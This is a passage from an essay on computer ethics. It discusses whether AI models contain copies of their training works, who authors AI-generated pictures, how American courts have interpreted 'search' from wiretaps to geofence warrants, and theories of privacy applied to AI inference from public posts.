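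By the time Moor published his questions, American courts and legislators had answered some of them by deciding that a machine-readable program could be a copy of a human-readable one and that a program could be owned as an expression. They had not settled how much of a program is expression. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), almost forty years after *Apple v. Franklin*, the Supreme Court considered about 11,500 lines of code that Google had copied so that programmers could keep using commands they already knew. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered the lines, rather than deciding the question, and ruled for Google because the copying was fair use.

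Not everyone shared the value behind these rules. Moor asked why intellectual property should be protected. In 1983 Richard Stallman, an American programmer, launched a project to write software that anybody could copy and change, because he thought it wrong to stop people from sharing programs. Someone who agrees with Stallman can accept everything the court said about chips and still think that Franklin's customers benefited from the copying.

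### Does a trained model contain its training works?

A trained AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights. Developers start with weights that produce nonsense and have a computer adjust them repeatedly as it processes huge numbers of texts, images or songs. Nobody can read a song in the finished weights, but that doesn't settle whether they contain a copy under European law, or under American law since the 1970s. The difficulty now is that a model can sometimes produce a recognisable song even though nobody can point to where it is stored.

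In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, which the English High Court decided in November 2025, a picture agency sued the developer of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Stability did not deny copying Getty's pictures during training, but its witnesses testified that the training all took place on servers outside the United Kingdom, and Getty dropped its claim about training. Getty also dropped its claim about the images the model produced, saying that Stability had agreed to block the prompts in question. Getty's remaining copyright claim was that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

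According to the law firm William Fry, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright, not because it stored Getty's photographs. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" under the statute can be intangible, but not that it can be an infringing copy if it has never contained a copy. Training had altered the weights, but she found that they were "purely the product of the patterns and features" learnt in training, in a passage quoted by another law firm, Wiggin (2025).

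A week later a court in Munich reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, had found that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, exactly or with small changes. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the prompts were as simple as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos". The court compared the answers with the originals and concluded that the lyrics were in the model, since chance could not explain such a close match with texts of that length. PwC's *LG München* adds that the court thought it irrelevant that the model held the lyrics only as probability values, because European law covers reproduction in any manner and any form.

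OpenAI also relied on the text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works to analyse them by computer. The Munich court accepted that the exception covers collecting texts and converting them into a form suitable for training. It did not think the exception covers a model that ends up containing the texts, because a copy of a whole lyric inside a finished product is no longer a step towards analysis.

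The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Getty had not argued that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures, while GEMA had shown the Munich judges nine lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced almost intact. The statutes also differed, since the English claim concerned importing an article and the German one concerned reproduction. One could consistently hold that a model contains copies of the works people can get out of it and no others. On this view, the question in the heading is badly framed, because the answer may differ from song to song.

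If a model's weights take up 4 gigabytes and its developers trained it on 2 billion images, it has 2 bytes for each image, about enough for two letters of the alphabet. It can't contain copies of most of those images, though it may contain copies of a few. Carlini and colleagues looked for such copies in Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They chose 350,000 of the pictures that occurred most often in its training data, had the model generate 500 images from the caption of each, and recovered near-copies of about a hundred of the originals. Their method would have missed pictures that need a different prompt, so the true number may be higher. But they recovered well under one in a thousand of the pictures they tried, even though these were the ones the model was most likely to have memorised.

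Even so, the two courts reasoned differently about what it takes for a model to contain a work. Smith asked what was in the weights, while the Munich judges inferred their contents from the model's output. Familiar comparisons give some support to each approach. A compressed music file is unreadable, but people count it as a copy because a computer can recover the song from it. A singer who knows the song by heart can also reproduce it, but people don't think her memory infringes copyright. A model resembles the file in that people can duplicate and sell it, and it resembles the singer in that it can produce much else and has no separate part that is the song. Anyone who uses one of these comparisons to settle the matter has to explain why the similarities matter more than the differences.

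In July 2026 the same Munich chamber ruled against Suno, a company whose AI model generates music. According to the court's press release, reproduced in DATEV's *Urteil GEMA gegen SUNO*, GEMA entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a musical style, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. The model produced recognisable versions of "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and four other songs. Suno argued that the prompts had steered the model towards the originals. That seems unconvincing for the melodies, since composers can set the same words to many different tunes. The court again concluded that the model contained the songs.

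The presiding judge, Elke Schwager, said that copyright could not disappear between training and a recognisable output, according to dpa-AFX's *Münchner Gericht schützt Musiker gegen KI-Nutzung*. This is a good reason to hold somebody responsible for the output, but a weaker reason to say that the model contains a copy. A cover band that plays a song without permission may infringe copyright even though the musicians don't contain a copy of it. The court could have protected the composers by forbidding the copying in training and the recognisable outputs, without deciding whether the model contains a copy. That decision matters in practice because, if the weights contain a copy, a company that merely stores them on a German server may be infringing copyright, even if nobody ever asks for the song.

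None of this is final. OpenAI has appealed, and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the higher regional court. In England, Tobitt (2025) reports that a judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" and noted that the point could affect software generally. That appeal was before the Court of Appeal in 2026, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described it as current in late November. The Munich judges had declined to refer their case to the European Union's highest court because they found the law clear. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to that court has meanwhile suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives answers that infringe copyright.

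In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to grant a news agency an interim order against OpenAI. The judge explained that a language model learns statistical patterns and does not ordinarily look up its training documents when it answers, according to the law firm Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026). American courts have mostly asked whether copying works for training is "fair use", a defence that depends on factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market. A court can decide this without deciding whether the finished model is a copy. In September 2026 a federal appeal court rejected the defence for a company that had trained a legal research tool on a competitor's case summaries, as Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026) reports.

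### The author of a photograph

The concept of an author came under strain much earlier, when photographers asked for copyright. In 1882 Napoleon Sarony photographed Oscar Wilde in his New York studio, and a lithographic company printed 85,000 copies of the picture without permission. The company argued that Congress had exceeded its power when it extended copyright to photographs in 1865, because the Constitution lets Congress protect the writings of authors, and a photograph is neither a writing nor the work of an author. It said that a painter decides where every line goes, while a camera mechanically records whatever is in front of it.

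Again, nobody doubted that authors should control their work, but making a picture had always involved both deciding how it should look and putting the marks on the surface. Sarony had decided how his photograph of Wilde should look, while light and chemistry had produced the marks. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884) the Supreme Court held that deciding how the picture should look was enough to make him its author. It defined an author as the person "to whom anything owes its origin", and relied on the trial court's findings that Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and evoked the expression on his face.

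The court said that the company's argument might be right about an ordinary photograph, but it did not decide that point. In practice, American courts came to protect ordinary snapshots too, reasoning that choosing where to stand and when to press the button is creative enough. Without much argument, they extended the protection given to a photographer who had arranged nearly everything in his picture to people who arrange very little.

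### Pictures from a prompt

In 1978 CONTU thought that computers would cause no special trouble for authorship. It compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter, an inert instrument that does only what people direct it to do, and concluded that whoever uses a computer to make a work is its author. This comparison was reasonable for the computers of the time, but it is less accurate for a system that can produce a detailed picture from a five-word request.

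Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, tested whether a machine could be an author. In 2018 he applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, as its author and himself as its owner. The Copyright Office refused. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court in Washington agreed with the Office, mainly because much of the statute would make no sense if a machine could be an author. The statute ties the length of copyright to the author's life, gives rights to the author's surviving spouse and children, and makes some protection depend on the author's nationality. Thaler pointed out that a company can be the author of what its employees write. The court answered that Congress had said only that an employer is "considered" the author, which suggests that someone else actually created the work.

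In March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). Thaler had eventually argued that he was himself the author because he had built and used the machine, but the appeal court refused to consider this argument because he had not properly raised it with the Copyright Office. The case therefore settles that a machine can't be an author under the American statute, but leaves open whether the person who uses one can be.

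The US Copyright Office addressed that question in part two of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025. It concluded that a person can have copyright in what they contribute to such a work, for example by altering a generated image, arranging several images in a book, or supplying a drawing that remains visible in the result. It also concluded that, with the technology now generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result to have copyright in it. The Office gave the example of a prompt for a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading a newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, or mention the human hand that held the newspaper in the resulting picture. The Office did not think that revising the prompt many times would give users enough control either, and compared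 it to rolling the dice again.

The Beijing Internet Court had decided otherwise in November 2023. A man named Li had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and a blogger used it, without Li's watermark, to illustrate a poem. The court held that Li was the author because he had chosen and ordered well over a hundred words and phrases for what should and should not appear, set the system's parameters, and adjusted both until he was satisfied. It reasoned that people do less of the work as their tools improve, as they did when they moved from drawing to photography, but should still be encouraged to create. It ordered the blogger to apologize and pay Li 500 yuan (about $70).

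The Office and the Beijing court reached different results, but both required a human author and looked for that person's choices in the finished picture. They disagreed about how much of the picture those choices must determine. The Office's standard seems hard to square with the treatment of snapshots. A tourist who photographs a busy square has copyright in the picture, although she does not choose the pigeons, the clouds or the passers-by. Unlike a user who writes a prompt, she can see what she is going to get before she presses the button. That may not explain the difference in treatment, though, because a photographer who leaves a camera in a forest, to go off when an animal walks past, can't see the picture in advance either.

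In 1988 the British Parliament tried to avoid this argument by providing that, if a work is computer-generated and has no human author, the law will treat as its author whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation. This assigns ownership without claiming that anyone wrote the work. But it can still be unclear who the owner is. When a user types a prompt and a company's model generates a picture, both the user and the company have made arrangements without which the picture would not exist.

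### No author, the user, or several authors

Philosophers and legal scholars have given three main answers to the question of who is really the author of a generated work. One is that it may have no author. Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, in *Authors and Machines* (2019), treat an author as someone who conceives a work and carries it out, either personally or through helpers and tools they control. A user who asks for a poem about autumn has an idea but hasn't conceived the particular poem, and neither have the developers who built the system. If the machine can't conceive anything either, the poem has no author.

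This view has the odd consequence that a moving and well-made poem may have no author, although readers will find it hard to read it that way. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that generative AI systems invite people to experience their output as if someone had expressed something in it, whether or not they believe anyone has. But the fact that readers experience a poem this way does not show that it has an author.

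Someone who thinks the user is the author can appeal to Sarony, who did not make the marks on the photographic plate but was the author because he had decided how the picture should look. Users who write long prompts, compare dozens of results and correct what they dislike are also deciding how a picture should look. The main objection is that people who commission portraits do this too. Suppose a woman asks a painter for a picture of her cat in a robe, sends back six versions with detailed comments, and accepts the seventh. The painter is still the author. It would be strange if she became the author just by doing the same things with a machine instead of a painter.

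A defender of the user can reply that the customer is not the author of a painting because the painter made the remaining choices, whereas with a machine nobody else has a competing claim. That is true, but it helps little, because the lack of a rival does not show that the user did enough to be the author. The reply works better as an argument about ownership, since it may be useful to give the picture to someone, and the user is often the person best placed to make something of it. The objection to the user's authorship also weakens as users do more themselves, since somebody who paints over half of a generated image has made that half in the ordinary way.

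The remaining answer is joint authorship, which could mean that the user and the machine are co-authors. Sondra Bacharach and Deborah Tollefsen argue in *We Did It* (2010) that co-authors, unlike mere contributors, have a joint commitment to making the work. A person who supplies a useful sentence without this commitment has contributed but is not an author. To count an AI system as a co-author, one would therefore have to show that it can commit itself to a project, which is a much stronger claim than that it produced most of the words.

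The developers, and the many people whose works went into the training, seem better described as contributors to the poem than as its co-authors. They can make commitments, but they did not make this one. A novelist whose books were in the training data has usually never heard of the user or the poem. Under American copyright law they would not be joint authors either, because joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into a single work. This leaves open whether anybody owes them something for the contribution.

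All three answers assume that authorship is one thing. Usually, an author makes the work, decides what it should convey, owns it at first, deserves credit if it is good, and is responsible if it is false or harmful. Generated works separate these roles, much as new medical techniques separated the roles of a mother. The roles were sometimes separate before. Politicians, for example, have long taken credit for speeches that other people wrote, and people generally understand the arrangement. It may be better to ask which role matters for the rule at hand than to ask who the real author is.

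### Credit and blame

Copyright settles who may sell a work but not who deserves credit for it. Anyone may lawfully print *Hamlet*, but a student who submits it as his own play is a plagiarist. Similarly, a user may deserve some praise for her skill in directing a system to generate a picture, even if nobody owns that picture under American law. If she passes it off as her own drawing, she deceives people, even if a court in Beijing would give her the copyright.

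Credit and blame may also follow different rules. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry* (2023) that people who use language models to write can deserve full blame for bad results but little credit for good ones. Credit depends on effort and skill, and a user may have needed little of either, whereas blame can depend simply on carelessness. A man who publishes generated medical advice without checking it can't excuse himself by saying that he did little of the work, because he is to blame for not checking it. This seems right, although it isn't unique to AI. Someone who forwards messages is to blame for spreading a false rumour but gets no credit for having written a good joke.

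Scientific journals had to make a policy on AI authorship quickly. After a few papers appeared in early 2023 with ChatGPT among their authors, *Nature* and other journals ruled that an AI system cannot be an author, because an author must be able to take responsibility for the work. They asked researchers to disclose their use of such systems instead. This policy is clear and easy to follow, but it is less convincing as an account of authorship, because a scientist who dies before her paper appears is still one of its authors, even though she can no longer answer for it.

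The Munich judges held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's reproduction of the lyrics because the company controlled the process and the prompts were simple. Meese notes that a user who deliberately provokes a reproduction may become responsible instead. In the later case, Suno argued that responsibility lay with whoever wrote the prompts, but the court disagreed because Suno had chosen the training data and ran the models. Being responsible for the copy does not make OpenAI the author of "Atemlos", since people usually credit a work to whoever made the creative choices.

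The courts have also said little about works that a model imitates without copying. A user can ask for a picture in the style of a living illustrator and get one that reproduces none of her drawings. Copyright does not generally protect a style, and for good reason, since artists have always learned by imitating each other. But imitation used to take years of practice, which limited the number of imitators. The illustrator may now lose commissions to thousands of people who never learned to draw, and it is still a moral question whether they, or the company that trained the model on her work, owe her credit or payment.

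## Privacy: from entering a house to inferring a fact

New technology has unsettled the word "search" more often than any other in American privacy law. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. Police usually need a warrant to search, and to get one they have to give a judge good grounds. If what they plan isn't a search, the Amendment doesn't require any grounds. As Moor pointed out, the Constitution supports privacy only implicitly, mainly by protecting houses against physical invasion. So whenever the police found a way to learn about people from outside their houses, judges had to decide whether it counted as a search.

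### Photographs and telephone wires

The best-known early argument for a right to privacy was about the press, not the police. In "The Right to Privacy" (1890), the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis complained about newspaper gossip and "instantaneous" photography. Until shortly before then, people had to sit still to be photographed, and they could hold the photographer to a promise about how he would use the picture. In 1888 an English judge had stopped a photographer from selling a customer's portrait as a Christmas card, partly because he had implicitly agreed with her not to. With a faster, portable camera, a stranger could photograph the same woman in the street without her knowledge, and she would have no promise to hold him to.

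Contract law could not deal with this, so Warren and Brandeis wanted courts to recognise a right "to be let alone" that did not depend on a promise. They argued that judges had long protected this right under other names. For example, courts let people stop their private letters from being published even when the letters had no literary or commercial value, which would be odd if courts were only protecting property. One limit on the proposed right was that it ended once a person had published the facts himself.

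Brandeis was a Supreme Court justice by 1928, when the Court decided *Olmstead v. United States*. Federal agents had spent months listening to the telephone calls of Roy Olmstead, who ran a large bootlegging business in Seattle. They had tapped the wires in the streets and in the basement of an office building, without entering his home or office. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote for a five-justice majority that this was not a search, because the wires were no more part of a house than the highways beside them. Brandeis dissented. He saw no real difference between a telephone call and a sealed letter in the mail, which the Fourth Amendment already protected.

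Taft's criterion of trespass was clear, but it had strange results as listening devices improved. In 1942 the Court found no search when agents held a sensitive receiver against an office wall and listened to the man next door. In 1961 it did find a search when police pushed a microphone into a shared wall until it touched a heating duct, although the people overheard had lost much the same privacy as the man in the 1942 case.

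The Court gave up the requirement of trespass in *Katz v. United States* (1967). Charles Katz had placed illegal bets by telephone from a public booth in Los Angeles, and FBI agents had recorded him with a device attached to the outside of the booth. The Court held that this was a search because the Amendment "protects people, not places". Later judges adopted the test in Justice Harlan's separate opinion, under which a search occurs when the government intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A man who shuts the door of a telephone booth expects nobody outside to hear him, and most people would consider that expectation reasonable.

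Expectation is a more flexible criterion than trespass, but the government can change what people expect. If it announced that it would record every telephone call, people would soon stop expecting privacy on the telephone, but that would not make the recording acceptable. In the 1970s the Court also decided that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they hand over to a business, such as the cheques they give a bank or the numbers they dial through a telephone company. This rule, which lawyers call the third-party doctrine, left people with little protection once they began to carry devices that continually send information to companies.

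### Heat and location

In 1992 federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana under lamps in his house in Oregon. They pointed a thermal imager at the house from a car in the street and saw that part of it was unusually warm. The appeals court held that this was not a search. According to the Federalist Society's summary, the court reasoned that Kyllo had not tried to conceal the escaping heat, and that the imager had shown only "amorphous 'hot spots'" and no intimate details.

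In 2001 the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. Its test, as quoted by Annenberg Classroom, was whether the police had used a device "not in general public use" to learn details of the home that they could not previously have known without going in. This made the walls of the house a boundary again, although nobody had crossed them. The test's obvious weakness is that the same scan might stop being a search if thermal cameras become common enough, even though it would reveal just as much. People can already buy one that clips onto a phone. The test also does not protect people outside their homes.

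Police had long followed people on public roads without a warrant, and in 1983 the Supreme Court let them use a beeper, a small radio transmitter, to help follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had used a GPS device to track a car for 28 days. Most of the justices relied on the older rule against trespass, since officers had attached the device to the car. But five justices, in separate opinions, thought that tracking someone for that long also invaded a reasonable expectation of privacy. Following someone for weeks used to be so expensive that police seldom did it, and people had relied on that without thinking about it.

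With mobile phones, the police don't have to attach anything. A phone regularly connects to nearby antennas, and the phone company keeps a record of each connection. In 2011 investigators looking into a series of robberies obtained these records for a suspect, Timothy Carpenter, without a warrant. One company handed over 127 days of records and another handed over two, according to the UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The records contained 12,898 location points in total, or about 101 a day. In 2018 the Court held that this was a search. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because people need a phone to take part in modern life, so they can't really choose whether to share such records.

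Duration seemed to matter a great deal. The Court held that obtaining seven days of records was a search, but did not decide whether the police could freely obtain records for a shorter period, such as a few hours.

The Supreme Court answered in June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000. Detectives had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search its records for every phone that had been within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google's Location History service logged a user's position about every two minutes, to within some twenty metres, and could estimate which floor of a building the user was on. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users. The officers then obtained two hours of movements for nine of them, inside and outside the 150-metre radius, and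 finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie.

The government argued that two hours of data reveals too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that one trip to a psychiatrist or a criminal defence lawyer can reveal a good deal. Some of the nine users had gone to homes, a school and a hospital. She also asked whether, under a six-hour limit, an officer could request the data from six in the morning until noon, and then from half past twelve until half past six. The ruling depended more on what the officers were able to look up than on what they had learned, because they could choose, after the event, which two hours to look at from a record of nearly everything.

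Six justices agreed that there had been a search, but one of them, Neil Gorsuch, rejected the test of reasonable expectations. He asked why two hours of digital tracking should violate an expectation of privacy when an officer could lawfully follow Chatrie in person for two hours. He thought the location record was a kind of diary that belonged to Chatrie, so it was one of his "effects". Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought the Court had abandoned the limits it set in Carpenter's case in 2018. Carpenter could not use a phone without creating records, whereas Chatrie had switched on an optional service that most Google account holders did not use.

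Kagan can answer Gorsuch's question, because no police force could have followed everyone near the credit union in case one of them robbed it. Alito's point about choice is harder to dismiss, although Google had pressed users to turn the service on without telling them in the prompt how often it would record them. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) expects that Chatrie will gain nothing, because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. The ruling also leaves unclear whether police may ask a search engine who typed certain words. Google moved its location records onto users' own phones in 2025 and says it can no longer answer requests like the one in this case.

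### Moor's theory of privacy

Philosophers have looked for an account of privacy that does not have to change with each new device. One popular idea is that privacy is control over information about oneself. Moor thought this demanded too much, because computers had "greased" information, making it move so easily that nobody can control where all of it goes. In "Towards a Theory of Privacy in the Information Age" (1997), he proposed instead that a person has privacy in a situation if norms protect her from intrusion, interference and access to information by others. He still wanted people to have as much control as was realistic.

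A hiker alone on a mountain has a kind of privacy because no one else is there. She loses it if another hiker comes over the ridge, but nobody has wronged her. Violating someone's privacy requires breaking a norm that protects her. These norms attach to situations more than to kinds of information. A professor's salary may be confidential at a private college but published at a state university. Norms can also give different people different access. In a hospital, doctors may read a patient's medical notes but not most of her bills.

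Moor's theory handles the court cases quite well. Washington state had made it a crime to intercept telephone messages, so Olmstead's callers had some privacy in Moor's sense even though the Supreme Court found no search. A house is a protected situation whether agents break down the door or photograph the heat it gives off. And someone who lets a telephone company record her location so that it can connect her calls has not agreed to let the police see it, just as a patient who shows her doctor a rash has not agreed to show it to the hospital's accountant.

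Moor's idea that a person has privacy if norms protect him is less helpful where the norms are unsettled. Before the Supreme Court ruled on Chatrie's case, the fourteen judges of the appeals court had split evenly on whether there had been a search, and applying this idea would not have broken the tie. Moor did offer some guidance about making new norms. One of his principles was that the people affected should know the rules, which counts against Google's uninformative prompt. But a clear notice that the police may see everything would satisfy that principle, so an objection to such a notice has to rest on the core values, particularly security.

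### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum started from the norms people already have. On her account, each social setting has rules about who may share what kind of information about whom, with whom, and on what terms. A practice that respects these rules has what she calls *contextual integrity*. Suppose a patient tells his doctor in confidence how much he drinks. The doctor may ask a colleague for advice, but may not tell the patient's employer. Telling the employer would be wrong even if the patient's friends already knew about his drinking.

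Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, stresses that Nissenbaum intended this as a way to explain why people object to new practices and as a first test of whether they are right to, not as a definition of privacy. A practice that breaks an established rule is suspect, because such rules often reflect what people in a setting have learned from experience. But the rule can be a bad one, and people may replace it if the new practice better serves the setting's purposes. Researchers have since used the framework to test language models.

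The framework explains particularly well what is wrong with the third-party doctrine, which treats a customer who gives a cheque to a bank on certain terms as if she had given it to everybody. It also clearly applies to wiretapping, because the callers were speaking to each other and the agents diverted their words. It applies less clearly to Kyllo's house, because nobody sends the warmth of a wall to anyone and there were no customs about infrared light. To apply it there, one would have to say that the real information was about what happens inside a house, which customs do govern.

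Another difficulty with relying on existing norms is that a new practice can become a norm if it lasts long enough. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. If police had used these warrants for thirty years and everyone had known about it, there might now be an established rule that the police can find out who was near a crime. Nissenbaum can reply that an established rule still has to serve people well. That is a good reply, but it means that she, like Moor, must eventually rely on other values to decide the hard cases.

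### A diagnosis from public posts

In all these cases the police obtained something that a person had not meant to give them. Inference can reveal a private fact from things a person chose to publish. For example, a retired teacher who writes public posts about gardening might mention one summer that his sweet peas have no scent. Later he jokes that his handwriting on the seed labels has become too small to read, and that his wife has moved to the spare room because he kicks in his sleep. Loss of smell, shrinking handwriting and acting out dreams can all be early signs of Parkinson's disease. An insurer uses an AI system to infer from the posts that he probably has it. He told nobody that he was ill, and he may not know it himself.

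Researchers have done simpler versions of this for some time. Eichstaedt and colleagues (2018), in *Facebook language predicts depression in medical records*, studied 683 emergency patients who shared their posts and records. Using only posts from before the first recorded diagnosis, their program told patients with depression from the others with fair accuracy, about as well as a screening questionnaire. Mussgnug lists later proposals to detect mental illness from facial expressions, tone of voice and patterns of movement, but regards them as among the most speculative uses of AI in the field.

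Language models have made it cheaper to infer personal facts from ordinary text, and they can infer a wider range of them. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for facts such as their age, income and home town. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. In one example, a commuter's complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" suggested that he lived in Melbourne, where drivers make such turns. Writing under a false name also offers less protection than it did. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen and colleagues used what people had written to match accounts belonging to the same person. At best, they found 68 per cent of the true matches while keeping 90 per cent of their proposed matches correct, whereas the best older method found almost none.

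The legal criteria don't help the gardener much. The insurer did not trespass, he had no expectation that his public posts would be hidden from strangers, and three sentences may be enough for the insurer to draw its inference. In *Kyllo*, the dissenting justices thought that the agents had merely inferred what was happening inside the house from heat on the outside, and that an inference is not a search. Justice Antonin Scalia replied for the majority that the Court had already called it a search when police inferred from a beeper's signal that a can of ether was in a house. But in both cases the police had used a device to collect information the resident had not offered, while the gardener published his remarks for anyone to read.

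On Moor's theory, whether the insurer violated the gardener's privacy depends on what the norms protect. If they protect the situation in which people keep medical records, the insurer has done nothing wrong, because it never accessed those records. If they protect the fact that he is ill, however anybody learns it, then a neurologist who notices his stiff walk at a bus stop has also violated his privacy, which seems too strict. A rule about what insurers may infer about their customers would be more sensible, and Moor's emphasis on security gives a reason for one, since the gardener may lose his insurance. But this would be a new rule, which Moor's theory does not supply.

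Contextual integrity does somewhat better at first. By custom, an insurance company asks questions about health, and the applicant knows what he is answering. An insurer that infers his health from his sweet peas bypasses that arrangement. But the framework describes how information passes from one person to another, and no one passed this diagnosis to the insurer. Nissenbaum addressed the problem in 2019 by comparing data to a food chain, in which people use simple data to produce more revealing data. She thought one could ask separately which norms apply to the result. This works when the result clearly belongs to a setting such as insurance or medicine. If a curious stranger asks a chatbot what is wrong with the gardener, it is hard to say which setting's norms apply.

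Neither theory deals easily with false inferences. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 customers are depressed, and that a system flags 70% of them and 30% of the rest. It will flag 340 people, of whom 270 are not depressed. The company has not gained access to any fact about the health of those 270, and no health information about them has reached the wrong people, because the inference was false. They may still pay more for their insurance. Their best complaint seems to be that the company judged them carelessly. Mussgnug similarly points out that psychiatrists making a diagnosis have procedures for ruling out other conditions, which a program that relies on correlations skips.

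### A constant value or a changed one?

One can read this history as the story of a single value. Brandeis thought the framers of the Fourth Amendment wanted to protect the individual against the government, whatever means it used. The National Constitution Center describes his dissent as an attempt to translate old principles for new technologies. Kagan wrote of Google's records that "[t]hat database is new, but the principle covering it is not". Moor's view was similar, although he did not count privacy itself among the core values. He thought it was the form the value of security takes in a large, computerized society.

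The opposite reading is that people came to value something else and kept the old word. Black, in *Katz v. United States*, objected that the Amendment was aimed at breaking into buildings and ransacking them, and that the Court had never before applied it to eavesdropping. In the 1960s and 1970s American courts also extended privacy to decisions about contraception and abortion, as Moor noted, and a person can lose the freedom to make such a decision without anyone learning anything about her. *The technology triad* (Hopster and Maas, 2023) offers a European example, arguing that digital markets had put privacy under pressure and that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation then "channeled and redirected" how the value developed.

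The contents of the regulation, which has applied since 2018, give this some support. It covers any information about an identifiable person, secret or not. People can ask to see what a company holds about them, have errors corrected, take their data to a competitor and sometimes have it deleted, even if they published it themselves. Warren and Brandeis, by contrast, thought that people lost their right to privacy in anything they had chosen to publish. In 2022 the EU's highest court decided that the regulation's special protection for sensitive data also covers facts that somebody could infer. The case concerned the name of an official's partner, which might reveal the official's sexual orientation. That inference is easy, however, and it is unclear whether the protection extends to less obvious ones, such as those drawn from a remark about sweet peas.

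Court rulings are weak evidence for either reading. Taft and Brandeis both knew how telephones worked, so new facts alone can't explain their disagreement. But they may have valued private conversation equally, because they disagreed about what the Constitution already protected, and Taft said that Congress could pass a law protecting telephone calls.

A general enough description can also make a value look constant. Almost any new right can be said to serve security or the wish to be let alone. The right to correct an error is harder to explain this way. Warren and Brandeis distinguished privacy from defamation, which concerns false statements that damage a reputation. They wanted to stop people from publishing true accounts of private life, so they thought the truth of a story was no defence. A customer whom an insurer wrongly lists as depressed has the opposite complaint, that the record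 is false. In Europe she can now bring that complaint under data protection law even if the insurer has told nobody else.

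## Does technology create new values?

Whether privacy is one lasting value or several different ones is part of the larger question of whether technology creates new values, which Moor seems to have answered in two ways. In 1985 he wrote that because computers open up new possibilities for acting, "new values emerge", and people have to reconsider old ones. In 1998 he complained that relativists underestimate how stable the core values are, and he attributed that stability to a common human nature. Brey (2000) follows the earlier remark, saying that changing computer practices may produce new values.

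The question matters to Moor's theory because he used the core values to choose between policies when no existing policy was adequate. If computers also changed those values, people would be using standards that the technology was changing to fill each policy vacuum it created.

### What Moor thought was new

Moor's example of a new value in 1985 was the creation of software, which people had come to value only in the previous few decades. This need not conflict with a fixed list of core values. People mostly value software for what it lets them do, learn or earn, which falls under the core values of ability, knowledge and resources. On this reading the two papers are consistent, because technology gives people new things to value without adding to the core values.

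Other passages from 1985 are harder to fit to the list of core values. Moor expected people to re-examine the values they attached to work once work no longer meant being at a certain place at a certain time. Executives working at home would lose their chance conversations with colleagues, and factory workers who directed robots by pressing buttons might take less pride in the product. Neither company nor pride in one's work is on the list. One could count both as parts of happiness, but if any value can be counted that way, no technology will ever require a new entry.

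Moor also wrote that comparing policies forces people to "discover and make explicit" what they prefer. An executive who misses her colleagues after a month at home may have discovered a value she always had rather than acquired a new one. It is often hard, even for her, to tell which has happened.

By 1998 Moor allowed for a good deal of change. He thought that the standards of a young science such as computer science evolve rapidly, that a person's values may change over time, and that angels, if there were any, might have different core values from ours. He claimed only that the list of our core values was stable. People can rank the seven goods on his 1998 list in 5,040 (7!) orders, not counting ties, and two societies with opposite rankings would still have the same core values. His evolutionary argument rules out a culture that gives freedom no weight, but not one that ranks it last.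 So technology could change people's priorities a great deal without changing the list.

### New species of old problems

In the 1990s philosophers argued about a closely related question, whether computing raises unique moral problems. *Foundational issues in information ethics* points out that people who said it did meant several different things. They might have meant that some acts involving computers have moral qualities that no other acts have. That is hard to believe, because words like "obligatory", "permissible" and "good" are supposed to cover the moral qualities of every act, and nobody has suggested what the extra quality would be. Most of the debate was instead about whether the problems were new.

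Johnson, in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, called these issues new species of traditional moral issues. They always involve familiar ideas, such as harm, privacy and responsibility, but computers add a feature that makes the usual rules hard to apply. She thought computers do this by changing the physical means by which people act. For example, someone alone in a room can now cause trouble for thousands of people by pressing a few keys to release a virus. A customer who buys a shirt from a computerised shop also creates a lasting record, which the shop can combine with others to build a profile of her.

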